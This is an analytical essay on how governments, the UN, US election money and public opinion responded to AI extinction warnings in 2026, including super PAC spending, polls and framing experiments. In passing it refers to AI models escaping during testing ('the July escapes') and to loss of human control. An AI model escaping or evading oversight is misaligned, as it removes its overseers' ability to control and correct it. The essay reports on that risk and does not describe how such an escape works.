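UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the warnings on 16 September. He named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality, and said that the world couldn't ignore concerns raised "especially by those on the frontlines of the development of AI" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His reference to insiders is good evidence that their warnings influenced what he said. He also argued that isolated,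 unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem. Forecasters expect Anthropic's delay in November to have almost no effect on the field, which supports his argument.

The Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, and Barrett reported that technology chief executives urged the UN that day to act. A rule that applied to every country would address their objection to slowing down alone. But executives also risk little by appealing to an organisation that cannot regulate their companies. One candidate to succeed Guterres wanted countries to regulate AI much as they regulate nuclear weapons (Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)).

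On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight. He wanted countries to report near misses as well as serious incidents, so that others could learn from them (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested they begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

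The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He also repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

Guterres went further than the Paris signatories by setting a one-year deadline, but his term ends on 31 December 2026, before he can enforce it. His successor will inherit a request that the United States opposes. The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance may matter more in the long run. The General Assembly created both in 2025, before the warnings, and such bodies often outlast periods of alarm.

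### Compared with Washington

These governments and the UN went much further than the White House in their official statements. Guterres called runaway AI an existential threat two days after Trump called the same fear a hoax. But the US was ahead in formal proposals, as members of Congress had written bills with specific duties and penalties, including a ban on superintelligence. Sobel's bill is the closest equivalent abroad. The 21 leaders and Guterres described what they wanted but published no draft treaty.

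None of the autumn's declarations or dialogues requires developers to do anything new. Europe has the strongest binding rules for the most capable models, but it adopted them two years before Coxon's post. The American chip restrictions are also binding, but they are designed to slow China rather than AI in general.

### Whether caution is easier without leading AI companies

The difference in tone must be partly because Norway and Sierra Leone give up almost nothing when they ask OpenAI to accept outside tests, whereas an American president has to consider investment, jobs and military advantage.

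However, it can't explain why Britain refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025 but signed the Paris Call 21 months later, since Britain did not lose its AI industry in between. It also predicts that far more governments would have signed the Paris Call than the nine that had by 10 November, since hardly any country has a leading AI company. France and Canada signed despite having Mistral and Cohere to protect, and both companies signed too. California, which has more leading AI companies than anywhere else, passed the first state law on catastrophic risk.

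Countries without such companies often want more AI. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants backed an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. In their closing declaration, they urged governments and investors to put more money into AI in the Global South.

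A country's place in the AI race may affect its response as much as whether it has companies in the race. If both sides slowed down, the leader would lose the chance to extend its lead and the country behind would gain time to catch up. Trump thinks China is about a year behind, and Bessent thinks its chip industry is many years behind. Xi could therefore sincerely want coordination out of self-interest, and American officials could distrust his offer for the same reason.

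## AI money and the 2026 elections

American politicians who call for limits on AI risk more than Norwegian ones, because AI investors may fund campaigns to defeat them. Two rival networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections. Democrats won both chambers in November, but neither the AI money nor the fear of extinction seems to have contributed much to their victory.

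### How money changes the risk

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to be safe even if that slows its development, but few choose a candidate on that basis, so a legislator gains few votes by writing a strict AI bill. If the bill provokes a super PAC, she may face millions of dollars in attack ads on whatever subject the super PAC thinks will hurt her most. A legislator who favours speed, or says nothing, faces that risk only if supporters of stricter rules pay for a campaign of their own.

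AI investors copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how such groups build a huge fund and use it to punish candidates who want strict rules and reward allies in both parties. Fairshake claimed credit when Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his Senate seat in 2024. Josh Vlasto, a former Fairshake adviser, now co-leads Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, founded Public First partly to remove this threat to candidates. He told NOTUS (*The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*) that candidates shouldn't have to fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they talk about AI policy.

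### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised backing. It supports light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, and it says it opposes policies that would help China overtake the United States in AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given it $12.5 million by the end of 2025. By the election, each had given $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

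The network's own fundraising totals call for caution because it can easily announce a large number, and larger numbers frighten more people. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported. But the main super PAC's filings show $50.8 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about $76 million. The rest was presumably pledges or money that affiliates had raised.

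Public First wants to keep the states' power to regulate AI, protect whistleblowers, and make developers tell the authorities about advanced models beforehand. It pledged to spend $50 million. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it went to elections. The non-profit nevertheless passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs between April and June. That money may have come from other donors, but Public First Action doesn't have to name them, and a restricted gift can free up unrestricted money for campaigns. Dario Amodei gave $1 million directly to the Public First super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, although OpenAI's president supports candidates it opposes.

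Leading the Future had $31.5 million in the bank at the end of June, after sending $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them. Spending was much closer, at $23.5 million for Leading the Future and $16.6 million for Public First by mid-July, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). A different count, from late June, puts the "pro-safety" groups ahead, at nearly $28 million to $22 million, probably because it includes allies outside the Public First network.

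Both networks support some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's official website. Calling one "pro-regulation" and the other "anti-regulation" therefore exaggerates their differences.

### Advertisements that left out AI

The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most of the ads these groups ran did not explicitly mention AI. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, ran an ad in a Texas primary promoting Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and "Trump conservative". Its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising for Gober, who won the nomination. Voters also cannot tell who funds the super PACs from names such as Jobs and Democracy or Defending Our Values.

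The reason is that a voter who distrusts AI won't like a candidate more because the AI industry supports him. Gober knows the industry helped him, but most of his voters don't, so his victory doesn't show what Texans think of AI regulation.

Public First's spending in Texas also did not always clearly fit its aims. It spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Republican who wants uniform national rules and promised to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework would override many of the state laws Public First wants to keep.

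### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future picked Alex Bores as its first target soon after he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, in October 2025. Bores, a state assemblyman and former employee of the data company Palantir, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most capable AI models. This time the network did advertise about AI, attacking laws like his in an early ad as a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

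Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. A super PAC set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen spent another $3.3 million supporting him. Spending totals for the race range from $21 million to $29 million, depending on which groups they include.

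Bores came second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies, "[I] won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Both sides had some reason to like the result. Leading the Future had kept the law's main sponsor out of Congress, which might deter the next sponsor. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that the attack had backfired, because Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved and the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated. Adam Kovacevich, who runs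 the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought both networks had failed, because one didn't stop a supporter of regulation from winning and the other couldn't claim to have elected its preferred candidate.

Calvin doesn't account for the $15 million. Bores's allies outspent his attackers by nearly two to one, so his rise may owe more to their advertising than to any backlash. A little-known candidate also often gains support as voters learn his name. Leading the Future can't show that it beat Bores either, because people had expected Lasher to win and he had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

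Other politicians can probably learn the most from comparing the two men. Both had supported the same law, but only the one most closely associated with it attracted an $8 million attack. A cautious legislator might conclude that they could safely vote for an AI bill but not write one. That would be a success for Leading the Future, since legislators can't vote for a bill that no one has written.

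### The record elsewhere

Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race. They rarely opposed each other in other races. American Mission helped three candidates win Republican nominations in Texas. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after openly criticising AI money, although the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

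The networks then largely avoided the races that would decide control of Congress. By late October, they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats, and held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Campaign finance specialists told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

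On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the competitive races in which AI groups spent money at some stage. The amounts below come from that list, except the higher South Carolina figure, which is Stan's.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
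| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Don Davis (D) |
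| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Party explains these results much better than AI does. Democrats won six of these seven races, regardless of which AI group had spent money or what it wanted, and CBS News (2026) found that economic issues had hurt Republicans across the country. Rogers lost in Michigan even though he had said in September that AI development must slow down. Andrews had called her opponent "Data Center Darline", but that does not show that AI money had become a liability.

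### Whether AI decided votes

Estimates of how many people voted because of AI run from 1% to 56%, mostly because the surveys worded the question differently. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several of them. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. About a quarter of voters in the Associated Press survey called AI data centres crucial. When TrueDot asked registered voters in late October to name their single most important issue, 3% chose data centres, which came 14th out of 15. OpenAI paid for that survey and would have liked a low number, but a survey by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put AI last, at 1%. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) adds that Buchanan's respondents still wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, among other industries.

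TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the high numbers. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, then asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, the share answering "a lot" or "some" was only 33%. People tend to say an issue influenced them when a pollster brings it up, so the 56% in NBC's poll probably overstates how many votes AI changed. Even in that poll, 89% called the cost of living a crucial or major factor.

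Voters were much clearer about data centres near their homes. By Lundry's count, they decided 47 local measures on data centres that day, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having one in their community, though they still mostly voted for Republican candidates. That is good evidence that voters can strongly oppose something without many of them switching parties over it.

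Few of these voters seem to have had extinction in mind. When TrueDot asked respondents what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose "AI harms", which could include extinction, lost jobs and dangers to children. Lundry calls 2026 an affordability election, in which a data centre was the part of the problem that people could see and vote against. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared for their careers. He also heard voters complain that the world was "less and less in their control", but they were talking about their own lives rather than about humans losing control of a superintelligence.

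These surveys can't rule out that Jacob Coxon's warning in September moved some votes, because none of the published questions separates extinction from the other worries. But voters who feared extinction would have had trouble acting on that fear, because in most races neither candidate had made it an issue. Resistance to data centres could still slow AI by making computing power scarcer, whatever the voters' reasons.

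### What the spending totals can't show

A political group can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI groups can do the same by putting money into safe seats. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups mostly back candidates who already agree with them. If such a candidate wins and then votes against regulation, the money may have made no difference.

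The totals also exclude lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly more than the two networks spent on all their primaries.

A super PAC can influence legislation in ways that spending totals don't show, because a member may drop a bill for fear of the group before it spends any money. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that legislators may fear angering an industry simply because it has spent heavily once and will probably do so again. Such fear is hard to measure, since few politicians would admit to it. Brown's career suggests that it can fade. He won back a Senate seat in Ohio in November even though the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million against him, more than it had ever spent on one race. But Leading the Future finished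 the election with just over $20 million unspent, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

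## What surveys and experiments show about coverage and opinion

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but few chose a candidate because of it in November 2026. Critics of extinction warnings think they draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Some campaigners who also fear extinction think the warnings frighten people without getting them to act. Researchers have tested both ideas, but not directly enough to justify either side's confidence.

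### How much of the news is about extinction

Extinction is a small part of press coverage of the dangers of AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an OpenAI model to list every negative effect of AI mentioned in English-language news articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They found 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that mentioned at least one. Of these, 50.6% covered risks to society such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.24% covered existential risk.

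That percentage excludes articles that mention no harm. The team started with 42,853 articles about AI, so by its count fewer than 3% of them raised existential risk. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%.

These figures are rough. Paywalls and dead links kept the team from reading about three-quarters of the articles it wanted, so the sample probably underrepresents the big subscription newspapers. The model was also only moderately accurate at sorting harms into categories, although it identified at least 70% of those that human coders had labelled existential.

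*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, looks more closely at American outlets. When right-leaning outlets covered AI safety, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable products. Right-leaning outlets also wrote a great deal about misuse, by which they often meant that the government or the companies would use AI to push left-wing views. A conservative who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may therefore have censorship in mind. However, only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles, or about 460, came from right-leaning outlets.

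Both samples end almost two years before Jacob Coxon's post, so they can't show how coverage changed in September 2026. In both, a short item also counts the same as a front-page story, whereas McCombs and Shaw separated major stories from minor ones. Extinction could therefore account for 7% of the articles but a much larger share of what people remember.

### Democrats and Republicans

How far apart Democrats and Republicans seem on AI depends on the question. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that nearly equal shares of Democrats (about 49%) and Republicans (about 47%) thought AI was very or extremely risky for society.

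Questions about government divide Democrats and Republicans more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey from February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the March edition of the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough. Some of this gap probably reflects opinions of Donald Trump, because Democrats asked about "the government" in 2026 are also judging his administration.

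Even so, AI divides the parties less than most subjects do. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so, and that 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey.

Americans' opinion of AI had worsened well before Coxon resigned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, though this only returned it to about its 2023 level. Republicans trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than other Americans do, but their trust fell the most, from 41% to 35%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also found that concern had grown by June.

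Polls by advocates tend to show broad agreement. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, called party differences "negligible". Voters in the institute's June poll preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, and preempting state laws was the least popular proposal. Independent polls also find majorities for regulation in both parties, so the institute's general finding is credible. But advocates choose which alternatives to offer and which results to publish, so their exact percentages deserve less trust.

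Supporters of a ban most readily quote a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm. The poll asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The firm published the results the day after Coxon's post, so nearly all respondents must have answered before hearing of him. Common Dreams' article doesn't name a sponsor or quote the question, and the wording matters a great deal for a proposal this complicated.

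Two weeks after Coxon's post, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 50% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |
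| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 80% | 59% |
| Data for Progress, published September 2026 | Support the Sanders–Casar proposal | 72% | 70% | 63% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |

The partisan gap in the YouGov poll probably isn't mainly a reaction to Trump calling the warnings a hoax that month, because Quinnipiac had already found a gap in March, when 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. Republicans seem to worry less than Democrats but support many of the same measures, so a Republican legislator who votes for a safety bill probably risks less with voters than one would expect from the figures on worry.

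Liberals and conservatives have moved apart since 2023 in how much they worry about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Conservatives' concern barely changed, even though right-leaning outlets had given existential risk somewhat more of their coverage, at least until late 2024. This is hard to explain if people simply worry more about whatever their news covers. Trump's promotion of AI may have offset the effect of the coverage on the right, but these polls can't separate the two effects.

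### Racing China

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage potential risks, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 chose careful development. This is a poor result for the framing of AI as a race, which JD Vance and other officials had been using all year.

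The question didn't test their argument very well, though. Vance claims that a cautious America could end up controlled by Chinese AI, but the question left respondents free to assume that the country could be careful and still win. It also had no option for people who want to go fast for other reasons, such as curing diseases sooner.

Voters are much less united on working with other countries. A May poll by Fox News (2026) found that 51% favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% favoured acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. This division is a problem for people who want a treaty with China.

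### Two questions about stopping AI

Data for Progress found 68% support for a pause and a ban. Three weeks later, the September edition of the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for the pace of AI development. 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% thought they should slow down. Taken alone, the first poll suggests that two-thirds of Americans want to halt advanced AI, while the second suggests that fewer than a third do.

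The most likely explanation for the 38-point difference is that the polls offered different choices. People who wanted a slowdown could choose one in Quinnipiac's poll, but in the other poll they could only support or oppose the proposal, and many presumably preferred a pause to nothing. A real change in opinion can hardly explain the difference, because Coxon's warning came between the two polls and should have increased support for stopping. One poll sampled likely voters and the other all adults, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

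In these polls, most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that they want to slow development but not stop it. In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The 68% is good evidence that voters would prefer the Sanders–Casar bill to doing nothing, but it doesn't show that they prefer it to a milder bill, which is the choice Congress is more likely to face.

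Questions about fear have a similar problem. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a national poll from a few months earlier in which only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The events of the summer may explain part of the difference, but the two answers are also compatible. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% should be very concerned and also say that extinction is unlikely.

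Headlines then exaggerate the answers. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The same day, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described what may be the same result as fear. By 18 September, Landymore's (2026) headline was *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Readers could easily take the three articles as separate confirmations, but they may rest on only one or two polls.

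### Support and salience

Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters is the clearest evidence that people can believe in the danger without making it a priority. Although 27% thought extinction likely, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of everyone polled, left AI out of their top two.

The claim in Jain's title that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Some may think the danger is decades away, and others that no politician can do anything about it. Some may also have said "likely" to a pollster without thinking much about what would follow. Their reasons make little difference to a candidate, since none of them will vote on the issue.

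Coxon's warning doesn't seem to have changed this, since hardly any voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue in November. The November surveys asked for one issue and Jain's asked for two, so comparing them doesn't show a fall in the share of voters naming AI, but it gives no sign of a surge either. Lack of awareness isn't the problem, since 78% told Annenberg in early 2026 that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

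### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many people who study the current harms of AI object that talk of extinction diverts attention from discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into steps. According to the objection, talk of extinction makes AI look powerful and attracts investment, gives technology executives a larger part in the debate, and lets companies discuss imaginary future systems instead of their products. Each of these effects then supposedly distracts from real harm.

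The paper argues that the links are weak. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and investment doesn't necessarily distract anyone. The paper concedes that a company could distract from present harms if its executives resisted regulation while promising to regulate themselves, or if it talked only about future systems and played down current problems. Those are fair criticisms of particular companies, but they don't apply to a scientist such as Geoffrey Hinton, who has asked for regulation.

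*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the objection that warnings of existential risk draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Three online experiments in 2024 included 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential threats. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

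Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small, but participants read only five headlines. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also made people slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm.

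One result in the second experiment favoured the objection. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was not quite statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce this fall. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.11 points, and the margin of error implied by the published figures makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

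The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of danger. But participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, while committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. The serious version of the objection is about these institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open questions about institutional agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

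The early evidence on funding doesn't support the claim that warnings of extinction draw money away from work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, just after the open letters, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount almost quadrupled. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. This evidence is limited, because foundations plan their grants well in advance and might have given even more without the debate about extinction.

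Governments have mostly kept working on present harms too, as Joe Biden did in much of his 2023 order. If anything, a present concern crowded out extinction risk in September 2026, when the House passed a bill on data-centre electricity costs but nothing on loss of control.

The critics' best example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which dropped its work on bias in 2025 and kept its work on extreme risks. An agency with limited staff does have to choose what to work on. However, the change came with a new emphasis on national security, and it is hard to tell how much the extinction warnings contributed to it. The objection is plausible for an individual agency or summit, but the evidence is against it as a claim about the public or legislation in general.

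### Whether extinction messages mobilise people

Trippenbach and colleagues criticise extinction warnings for a different reason. They want strong rules against catastrophic risk, but they think talking about extinction is a bad way to get them. This makes them more credible critics than people who dismiss the danger. However, two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, whose research favours talking about everyday concerns.

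Trippenbach and colleagues expect three habits of mind to make warnings about AI less effective. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them. They also engage poorly with dangers they can't connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues took these ideas from other fields and concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI warnings.

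In an older YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using a chatbot may make the danger easier to imagine, but the frequent users may also have been younger or followed AI news more closely.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents saw four random messages at a time, fifteen times, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged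 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But it only ranks the messages, so the theme that came last could still persuade many people. It also measures what people think would make them act rather than what does. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, which casts some doubt on the winning theme.

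Three messages are also a very small sample for judging a theme. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. One badly written message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. A law prompted by teenagers' suicides, for example, could require safety tests and outside audits. The 2025 fight over the moratorium supports this hope, since worries about children and musicians did much to defeat the measure. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could instead end with parental controls on chatbots, which would do nothing about a model that escapes during testing.

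#### The reported fall in concern

The Seismic Foundation has also reported that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%. If that is right, the public was losing interest as the evidence of danger grew. But the two figures may not come from matching samples and questions. The foundation's June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and opinions about AI differ a lot between countries. As late as November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control was steady at around 60%.

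No American poll series shows a comparable fall. Between 2023 and 2026, YouGov found rising concern about extinction among liberals and no real change among conservatives. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. None of these polls used the foundation's wording about loss of control, and worry may have fallen in other countries but not in the United States. Still, answers to the two September questions about stopping AI differed by 38 points, mostly because the questions offered different options, so a change of format could easily produce a 31-point fall. Until the foundation shows that it asked similar people the same question, the fall is weak evidence that the public stopped worrying.

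#### What autumn 2026 adds

Coxon's post was as blunt a warning as most campaigners would dare to write, yet people shared it widely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people shut out talk of their own deaths. By the end of September, nearly three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. In March, 41% had told YouGov that they were concerned about the human race ending, but the two results aren't directly comparable because YouGov's question was about "a technology" rather than AI.

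The message test compared themes and wording but did not compare speakers. Coxon was an insider, and the July escapes had supplied the concrete example that Trippenbach and colleagues thought the subject lacked. Unlike a warning about jobs, an extinction warning may need a credible speaker and a recent incident.

However, the one good comparison of opinion before and after the post shows very little change. Quinnipiac found that 55% of respondents in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives. That question may not capture fear of extinction, since someone can fear extinction in 2030 and still find a chatbot useful today. But in September 52%, including many who had heard the warning, were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own.

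Trippenbach and colleagues are therefore probably right that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign, at least one that has to win votes. Their advice is less convincing if they mean it for every audience. Members of Congress responded to Coxon within days, and ControlAI's briefings won over many British politicians. A politician who takes the warning seriously can write a bill even if few voters would have asked for one.
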